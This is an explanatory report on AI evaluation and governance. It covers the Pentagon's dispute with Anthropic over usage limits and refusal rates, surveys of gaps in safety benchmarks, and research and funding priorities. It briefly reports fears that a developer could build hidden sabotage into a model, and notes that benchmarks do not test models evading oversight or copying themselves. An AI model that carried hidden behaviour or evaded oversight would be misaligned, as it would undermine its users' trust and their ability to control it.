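Anthropic said Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but it gave no scores, so the statement is hard to interpret. A model that refuses less should score differently on some refusal tests, and the same score could count as a failure in a model for the public and a success in one for analysts.

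A customer might want its own version of a model because some users, such as disease researchers, have good reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should treat with caution. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work.

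### The 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The office wanted AI agents for warfighting, intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025). According to Breaking Defense (2025), OpenAI had received its award a month before the others, and the total would reach $800 million only if the office used all its options.

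The contracts stayed secret until a lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes their purpose as prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which could describe almost anything an army does. But the contracts also allowed the department to give the companies benchmark datasets for the department's own uses, along with briefings on missions and threats. A developer with a customer's benchmarks knows much more precisely what to train for than one with only the statement of purpose.

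In return, the companies agreed to brief the department on their models and forecast the risks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products.

### The dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

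Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If he did not, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court later pointed out that these threats conflict, since by using the Act the department would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

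Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

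The department had relied on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and that the evidence did not support the label. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision under the other law, by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing security work.

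The appeals ruling lets the department continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Two weeks before the ruling, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the filings). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

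### Who should set the limits

The department's main argument is about democratic authority. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and the president and his officials, who answer to voters, decide what it does within those limits. A company's executives answer to neither voters nor the chain of command. If the company's terms of service forbid something the law allows, its executives in effect gain a veto over military decisions.

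The department also worried about having to ask Anthropic for permission in the middle of an attack. According to Michael, Anthropic's negotiators said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

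Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued against autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei told the department this, and added that Anthropic knew its models' failures better than a customer could. The usage policy similarly describes its restrictions as covering applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". These restrictions work like the out-of-scope field on a model card, but customers have to sign the policy.

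Surveillance raised a question of rights. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful only because Congress had not yet considered it. In the department's view, Congress should close that gap. The department wanted the contract signed by Friday, however, and Anthropic could answer that Congress may take years to act.

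If tests showed that Claude made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, Anthropic's stated objection to autonomous weapons would be much weaker, but a model that tracked millions of Americans more accurately would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

In court, the department also relied heavily on the argument that Anthropic might secretly train its moral views into a future model. Anthropic replied that a model doesn't change once the department has it, and that the company can't alter it or shut it down from outside. That addresses the fear of sabotage during an operation, but not of something built in beforehand. Testing before use would reduce that risk but not remove it, because testers can try only some of the situations a model will meet. Testing has the same limit for every supplier's models, though, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any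 other "black box" model. The government had also continued to discuss joint work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos, which would be odd if it feared sabotage.

The courts also disagreed about why Anthropic was punished. In an April order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court attributed the punishment to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses. The California court attributed it mainly to the company's public criticism. This difference matters to other suppliers because a company can keep quiet about its limits more easily than it can give them up. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

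Nobody disputed that the department may choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. So even if Anthropic won completely, the department would not have to buy a model with limits it dislikes.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound much like those the department had refused to accept from Anthropic.

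The wording may explain the difference. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a few days after signing, OpenAI and the department added a clause that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", including through purchased personal data. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a loophole. The clause also refers to existing laws, and The Intercept's reporters conclude that the agreement as a whole allows whatever the government considers legal.

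OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It says that its models run only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, that its safety software stays in place, and that OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. If this is accurate, OpenAI has a technical check that Anthropic lacked. Outsiders can't confirm it because the government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section.

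Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks. The documents released so far on their contracts have no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those on classified use. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. This evidence is too incomplete to conclude that Google and xAI accepted no limits.

### What a large customer can change

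Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. But the company estimated that the full set of government measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, partly by driving away defence contractors. The department could therefore threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue than the contract was worth when it asked for different terms.

The disputed terms were a weak safeguard on their own because Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or block a forbidden use. BigScience similarly couldn't see whether people obeyed BLOOM's licence. The bans would have depended mainly on officials and lawyers taking the contract seriously. That can limit what a large bureaucracy does, and the department evidently expected the bans to constrain it, since it would otherwise have had little reason to fight them.

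The department also tried to influence the refusals trained into models, which take effect without anyone consulting a contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft from the department and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation within hours. The later agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

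The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its reporting calls for some caution, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the department asked for the wording. This doesn't show that OpenAI supplied such a model. A low refusal rate wouldn't necessarily be reckless either, since an air force has little use for a model that won't discuss an airstrike. The rate would need to be broken down by type of request, because refusing to summarise a battle report is very different from refusing to compile a list of protesters.

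The customer has the most control over the tests. Before the department approves a new Claude model, its own staff and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, so the department can decide which failures should keep a model out of service. It has an obvious reason to test for accuracy, but less reason to test for harm to people outside the department, such as Americans whose data an analyst collects by mistake.

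### Public tests and secret uses

The US military has paid for public tests before, such as FERET and DARPA's speech contests. Some current public tests are also relevant to military work, such as those in the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, which cover hacking or malicious coding. Developers report these abilities as dangers, though a customer with permission for offensive cyber operations may want them. But a good score in a hacking exercise is little evidence that a model can identify a military target or summarise an intercepted phone call.

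The most relevant evidence for those tasks would be the department's own benchmark datasets and evaluation results. Publishing them could show an enemy where the models fail, so there is a case for some secrecy. For the same reason, the lack of a public result can't be attributed to neglect, as it sometimes can with a consumer product. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, criticizes "minimal transparency" in military AI and companies' growing role in testing and overseeing technology they profit from.

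Secrecy also hides which exceptions a supplier has granted. Anthropic's general policy lets the company adjust its rules for a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes that the policy has no mechanism for telling the public when the company does this.

A supplier may not know how a military buyer uses its model. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

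## What surveys of safety and social-impact tests find missing

Military agencies keep most of their test results secret, but many developers publish something about how they tested a new model, and academics publish benchmarks that anyone can run. Several groups of researchers have reviewed this public material and counted the risks it covers. Their counts help show whether the gap in ChatGPT's tests of personal advice is typical.

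*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), an early count from Google DeepMind, collected more than 200 safety evaluations published from 2018 to 2023. Most tested only text, although models could already produce images and sound. Some known risks had very few tests, and most evaluations assessed a model's output without accounting for who would use it or how.

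### Social impacts in developers' reports

Reuel and colleagues, whose survey found the decline in carbon reporting mentioned earlier, looked for seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. They read what developers published at the release of 186 models, along with 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. Each source got a score for each impact:

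| Score | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the impact |
| 1 | A vague mention, for example that the developer checks for bias |
| 2 | A concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context |

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, a gap that probably exaggerates the difference in effort. A developer's report got a zero for every impact it left out, whereas Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for papers on each impact, so a study was usually in the sample because it had tested something. The scores show that people who set out to study bias describe their tests well, and that developers often report no bias test.

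The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published after release. The quarterly averages for the 186 release reports give an overall average of about 0.56. Universities averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits 0.56, and governments 0.36.

Combining the quarterly averages into years gives the following trend:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Sensitive content | Data labour |
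|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

New developers who never reported much could account for part of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent one, and reporting by Google and Anthropic declined similarly. The decline is less certain for bias than for environmental impact, because the bias score jumped to 1.09 in the last quarter, though only 11 models came out in those months.

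Only 8% of the developers' reports, about 15 of the 186, mentioned data labour. Outsiders with access to a model can make up for missing bias reports by testing its answers for stereotypes, but only the developer knows whom it hired to label data and on what terms. OpenAI had described its labellers in some detail for InstructGPT, so such reporting is possible.

The survey left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so a company that spent nearly all its testing budget on such tests could score close to zero. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models in the sample.

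### Unreported and untested impacts

A score of zero for bias may only mean that the company did not publish its results. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers to learn more about the reasons for such scores.

One of them, who worked for a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is fairly direct evidence that intended use affects which tests are run, since a company that wants customers to adopt a product will test what those customers care about. The same person said that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that the company plays it down in the current political climate. If so, the company may know more about its models' biases than it reports.

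Another interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Concern for reputation explains this gap better than the difficulty of measuring emissions does, because developers were reporting environmental impacts in 2022 and the task is unlikely to have become impossible since. Emissions are still hard to measure, since they depend on where a data centre gets its electricity, and some operators won't disclose even their postcode.

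Sensitive content received the most consistent coverage. Interviewees said that it is easier to define and measure than the other impacts, and that business customers worry about being embarrassed by a toxic chatbot. Both reasons favour the same tests, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Interviewees also said that data labour lacks attention and good methods. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, and few developers outside Europe and North America agreed to take part.

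### Known and unforeseen risks

Developers can report a result only if somebody has built a test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people understand the risks they test:

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Offensive answers to a fixed set of prompts | 170 |
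| Expected but not well understood | New ways to get round a model's refusals | 33 |
| Understood elsewhere but overlooked in safety testing | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Wholly unforeseen | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact | 2 |

One would expect the first row to be the largest, because risks move there once researchers discover them and learn to test for them. Sycophancy is an example. Yu and colleagues list it among the surprises that Perez and colleagues found in 2023 by having language models write large numbers of test questions. The Perez benchmark is one of the two in the last row. The risk was already familiar when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025, so more exploratory benchmarks would not have prevented that failure.

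Exploration matters more for risks like the one at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, where nobody had thought of misuse. A benchmark may be a poor tool for this because its designers must choose the questions and scoring rule in advance. Experts who are free to try different ways of making a model misbehave can follow up on an odd answer. Their work often doesn't become a benchmark, so this survey would miss much of it.

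Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of the risks they leave out, which is more worrying. Adding one takes a paragraph. If the makers of a jailbreak test note that it excludes manipulation over several messages, a chatbot company knows what else to test. Without the note, the company may take a good score as evidence of safety in general. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 have this gap because they use only single exchanges, whereas the teenagers' conversations that worried Common Sense Media could last an hour.

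Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming", then read the benchmarks in batches. They had stopped finding new kinds of problems after 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for discovering what goes wrong but weaker for estimating how often, because they did not draw a random sample. The survey also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every large developer uses.

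### From a failure rate to expected harm

The quality of a test matters as much as its existence. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those justify the distinction with anything firmer than the makers' own judgement. A failure rate alone doesn't tell a developer how much harm to expect. For that, they propose multiplying three quantities:

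expected harm = failure rate × number of occasions × harm per failure.

Suppose a chatbot built for coding fails 1% of the time in each of three uses. All the numbers are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

| Use | Requests per month | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 900,000 | 1% | 1 | 9,000 |
| Personal advice | 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 100,000 |
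| Help with a biological weapon | 10 | 1% | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A table of benchmark results would show three identical scores, even though personal advice causes 11 times as much expected harm as coding, with a ninth as many requests. Reducing the failure rate for advice from 1% to 0.9% would reduce expected harm by 10,000 points, more than the 9,000 from eliminating every coding failure. The developer might still work on coding first, because those are the failures its paying customers complain about.

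Data on real use can also change how risks compare. Yu and colleagues combined the rates at which 20 models refused harmful requests with the frequency of such requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 81% of test prompts for sexual content and 85% of those about violence or extremism. But sexual content appeared in 5.9% of the real conversations and violence or extremism in 0.8%. For every thousand requests of all kinds, the model would therefore give an estimated 11.5 or so harmful answers involving sexual content and about 1.2 involving violence or extremism. WildChat's users aren't typical of all chatbot users, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

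They also estimated what copyright violations might cost a small chatbot service in a year. The calculation shows how quickly the assumptions pile up:

- 1,000 daily users send ten messages each, or 3.65 million a year.
- About 1% of messages contain a jailbreak.
- About 0.6% of jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted text succeed.
- About 2 in 1,000 copyright complaints lead to a lawsuit.
- A typical award is $31,591.

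Multiplying these factors gives an expected loss of about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten or so and get $10,000. The result could be much too high, because most jailbreaks have nothing to do with copyright and most violations probably never lead to a complaint. It could also be much too low, because an expected loss should use the average award instead of a typical one, and a few awards run into millions of dollars. If the awards are spread as the study's figures suggest, the average is around $400,000, and the expected loss rises to about $175,000.

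Some safety researchers distrust this kind of arithmetic for AI. They argue that failures come from complicated interactions between people and machines, so a probability estimate can give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem, and that engineers in those fields use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude, then add a safety margin. The copyright example supports a weaker version of this claim, since the estimate is useless for setting a budget but making it shows which assumption matters most.

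### The case for testing severe harms first

The weapon in the invented table causes most of the expected harm although hardly anyone asks about it. This is the main argument for prioritizing weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers over everyday failures. Someone who gets bad advice can sometimes ask a friend or sue the company, but nobody can undo an epidemic. These dangers also depend on what a model can do, whatever its maker says it is for. Advertising a model for writing emails doesn't make it less useful to a hacker, so a company has good reason to test for severe harms even if they have nothing to do with the intended use.

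However, the ranking depends on numbers that nobody knows. If help with a weapon caused 100,000 points of harm per failure instead of 10 million, its expected harm would be 10,000, far below that of personal advice. Some social impacts are also certain, since every large model uses electricity. And a company that puts weapons first can still measure social impacts afterward. An energy bill is much easier to read than the results of a biosecurity test, so concern about weapons can't explain why a rich company publishes neither its electricity use nor its emissions.

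The EU has written a version of this priority into its AI Act, which places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the duties depend mainly on a model's scale rather than its stated purpose. These providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

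A code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts prepared it with input from many interested groups, according to Sidley's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The final version came out on 10 July 2025, after three drafts (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies don't have to sign it, but those that do get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that show compliance in other ways.

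The code names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide what counts. The four named risks do not include bias, environmental impact, data labour or ordinary bad advice, although a chatbot that flattered millions of people into dangerous decisions might count as manipulation, which is one of the four. A company that tests mainly what regulation requires now has a strong reason to study those four risks and much less reason to study the rest.

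The code also affects who can see the evidence. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that signatories must document a model before putting it on the EU market, keep the documents for at least ten years, and give the EU's AI Office the latest version of them on request. Regulators can therefore obtain information that a survey of public reports would record as missing.

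### Common benchmarks compared with the EU code

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examines whether well-known benchmarks could provide evidence about the risks in the code. Its latest version covers six that large developers often report: MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam (knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard and CommonsenseQA (reasoning), BBQ (bias), and TruthfulQA. Together they contain 194,955 questions.

The code lists 13 capabilities that could contribute to systemic risks, such as hacking, and nine "propensities", or tendencies, such as making things up. Experts matched 597 questions to these lists by hand. The researchers then tested three language models on the same task and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers were closest to the experts', to classify all the questions.

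In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the relevant questions bear on the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to invent facts, and 31.2% on unreliable performance. The shares overlap because one question can match several items. Other items get almost nothing:

| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
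| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

The large numbers of hallucination and bias questions are less impressive than they look. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU and are included because a wrong answer is a false statement. But a model that picks the wrong option on a multiple-choice test hasn't necessarily invented anything. BBQ supplies 96% of the bias questions, so the result for bias depends almost entirely on one benchmark with a mainly Western idea of prejudice.

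The same problem affects the comparison with the four named risks. *Bench-2-CoP* reports coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for weapons, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because the paper counts hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only the 642 questions in the table, 0.3% of the total, test manipulation directly, so this risk is hardly covered either.

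The zeros are less alarming than they look, though, because nobody would expect a common-sense quiz to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Developers test such abilities separately, as OpenAI did with its hacking exercises for GPT-6 Astra. *Bench-2-CoP* acknowledges that companies also use specialised and often confidential evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but doesn't count them. Its results are therefore good evidence that a company can't use scores on these six benchmarks to show compliance, but they provide little evidence about which risks the company has tested.

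Bias is prominent in the public benchmark questions that *Bench-2-CoP* counts, but Reuel and colleagues found very little about it in what developers chose to report. Together, these results suggest that a lack of tests is not the main reason developers say so little about bias. One interviewee disagreed, saying that no evaluations exist for bias because it depends so much on context. A developer could reasonably doubt that BBQ measures what matters in its own product, but it could still report the score and explain the doubt.

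These surveys all start from somebody's list of risks, so they miss whatever the list leaves out. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this by taking the list from inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of concepts, and checked which concepts became active as the model read ten benchmarks. In Meta's Llama 3.1, 314 concepts never became active, including some legal ones. Discussion of English Premier League football was among the most covered concepts. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay was among the least covered, though it matters a good deal for a chatbot that teenagers use. The method can't find concepts that the autoencoder fails to pick out, and many of the concepts it finds don't deserve a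 test.

### Interviews with benchmark makers

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who make safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university, from November 2025 to January 2026. The interviewees wanted their benchmarks to help researchers measure progress, compare models and hold developers to account, but often didn't know whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but couldn't tell whether any developer had adopted it.

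The interviewees from industry did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They described internal tests that draw on users' conversations and feedback and on deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. A company can adjust these tests whenever its product or users change. Surveys of public benchmarks may therefore miss the tests that most influence a product, although outsiders can't check the quality of the private tests.

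Public benchmarks also go out of date. One interviewee thought a test prompt was valid only until somebody shared it, because developers would then collect it as training data, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. He was the only one of the five who regularly updated a benchmark. The others had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and the lack of evidence that anyone would find an update useful. A survey that counts abandoned benchmarks as coverage therefore overstates how much is covered.

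Some interviewees were held back by how hard harm is to measure. The university researcher, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. His team held several training sessions and rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Another interviewee thought such disagreement was worth keeping, because a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean nothing in another. On that view, a benchmark should record the range of opinions instead of forcing a single correct answer. Recording that range would make a pass rate even harder to interpret.

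Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the field, and Li and colleagues had no independent check on what they said about their employers' tests. But their accounts help explain how a risk can have a published benchmark and still go untested in a product. Li and colleagues suggest that companies publish general descriptions of their internal tests, and that a body such as NIST collect information on which benchmarks developers use.

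## Where safety research and spending go

Public benchmarks and companies' private tests depend on earlier research, which needs funding. If safety work follows revenue, researchers should know most about the failures that bother paying customers. Published papers and budgets only partly support this idea.

### The count of safety papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The researchers used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the language model also sorted into eight topics, such as alignment (making a model behave as people intend) or ethics and bias.

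A separate search of titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance and persuasion found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of their respective totals. When several institutions wrote a paper together, each got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

The percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not just the safety papers, so a paper on predicting share prices could count under finance. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers were also safety papers.

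The search probably missed relevant work too. The words listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about patients or diagnosis might not match. Research on general methods can also help in a field it never mentions. For example, a method for getting models to admit uncertainty could protect patients even if it was tested only on trivia questions.

### Companies compared with universities

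Strauss and colleagues attribute the low company share to commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts possible future catastrophes ahead of present harms. Commercial incentives alone can't explain the low share, because universities don't sell chatbots and their share is only about two percentage points higher.

The differences between areas tell us more. This table converts the counts into papers per thousand:

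| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies devoted about twice the share of their papers to accuracy that universities did. Without accuracy, the total falls to about 3% for companies and about 5% for universities. This supports the commercial explanation, since nearly every paying customer wants correct answers. The result for finance fits less well, because banks are valuable customers too. In medicine, universities may be ahead partly because several have medical schools.

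Profit could also hold back university research indirectly. Companies have records of how people use their products, but outside researchers rarely see them. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good commercial reasons to keep these records private, since they might reveal bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. This limited access could help explain why Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on chatbot addiction or relationships with chatbots, which are hard to study without long, real conversations. Limited access explains less about medicine, where researchers can write their own test cases, as the Mount Sinai team did.

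Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, about 16% compared with 12%. That doesn't necessarily mean they cared more about harm, because the alignment topic includes work on making models helpful, and InstructGPT showed that such work can also produce a better product.

Papers are an incomplete record of what companies do. Only four in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies have filtered their models' outputs for years. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards and seem to have missed the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. They also cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had slowed its publications to protect its competitive edge. Their data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT, so they can't show how companies responded to it.

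### Newer counts

More recent counts sort papers by topic rather than by use, so they don't show whether the 4% and 6% have changed. Stanford HAI counted 1,521 papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences in 2025, 19% more than the year before. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias with 462. The number of fairness papers rose by 13% while developers were reporting less about bias, which is further evidence that a shortage of research isn't the main reason they report so little.

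At the four general conferences, responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers, roughly the same as in 2019. But research on relationships with chatbots has begun to appear. Stanford HAI describes INTIMA, a 2025 benchmark with 368 prompts from imagined users looking for companionship. The four models tested encouraged attachment more often than they set limits.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares three companies by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The safety share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. These changes may reflect publicity more than research, because Anthropic could have kept up its safety work while announcing more products. The method also counts a short post the same as a year-long project.

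### What foundations and governments pay for

Charitable foundations have less reason than companies to follow revenue. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Those with a figure for 2025 gave about $570 million that year. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and money that passes from one funder to another may count twice. These four funders show the main priorities:

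| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber threats, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly threats to human survival |

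Some of Coefficient's $1 billion may go to dangers other than AI, but most of the money in the table is for severe harms, including many that no customer would pay to prevent. A deliberate priority on severity explains this better than intended use does.

How funders define safety can also affect which work they support. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics. Only the safety papers used terms for catastrophic risk, while the ethics papers covered effects on workers and the environment much more. A foundation that looks for "AI safety" projects may therefore see few proposals about data labour, even if it has no objection to funding them.

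British government spending has a similar emphasis. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that four security programmes get two-thirds of the £621 million listed in an October plan. The plan includes £100 million of public money for a biosecurity laboratory, according to Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in technology credits. NVIDIA has separately promised British safety researchers $250 million in computing over five years (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026).

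Much of the future money for independent research may depend on the companies it examines. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this ties scrutiny of AI companies to their market value. Coefficient tries to limit the conflict of interest by donating its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity. That protects its own judgement, but donations could still shrink if AI shares fall.

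### What companies spend

AI developers don't appear to publish their total safety spending. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and calls the investment "a rounding error" compared with spending on making models more powerful. Headcounts are a rough guide because they leave out computing costs and engineers who work on safety only part of the time.

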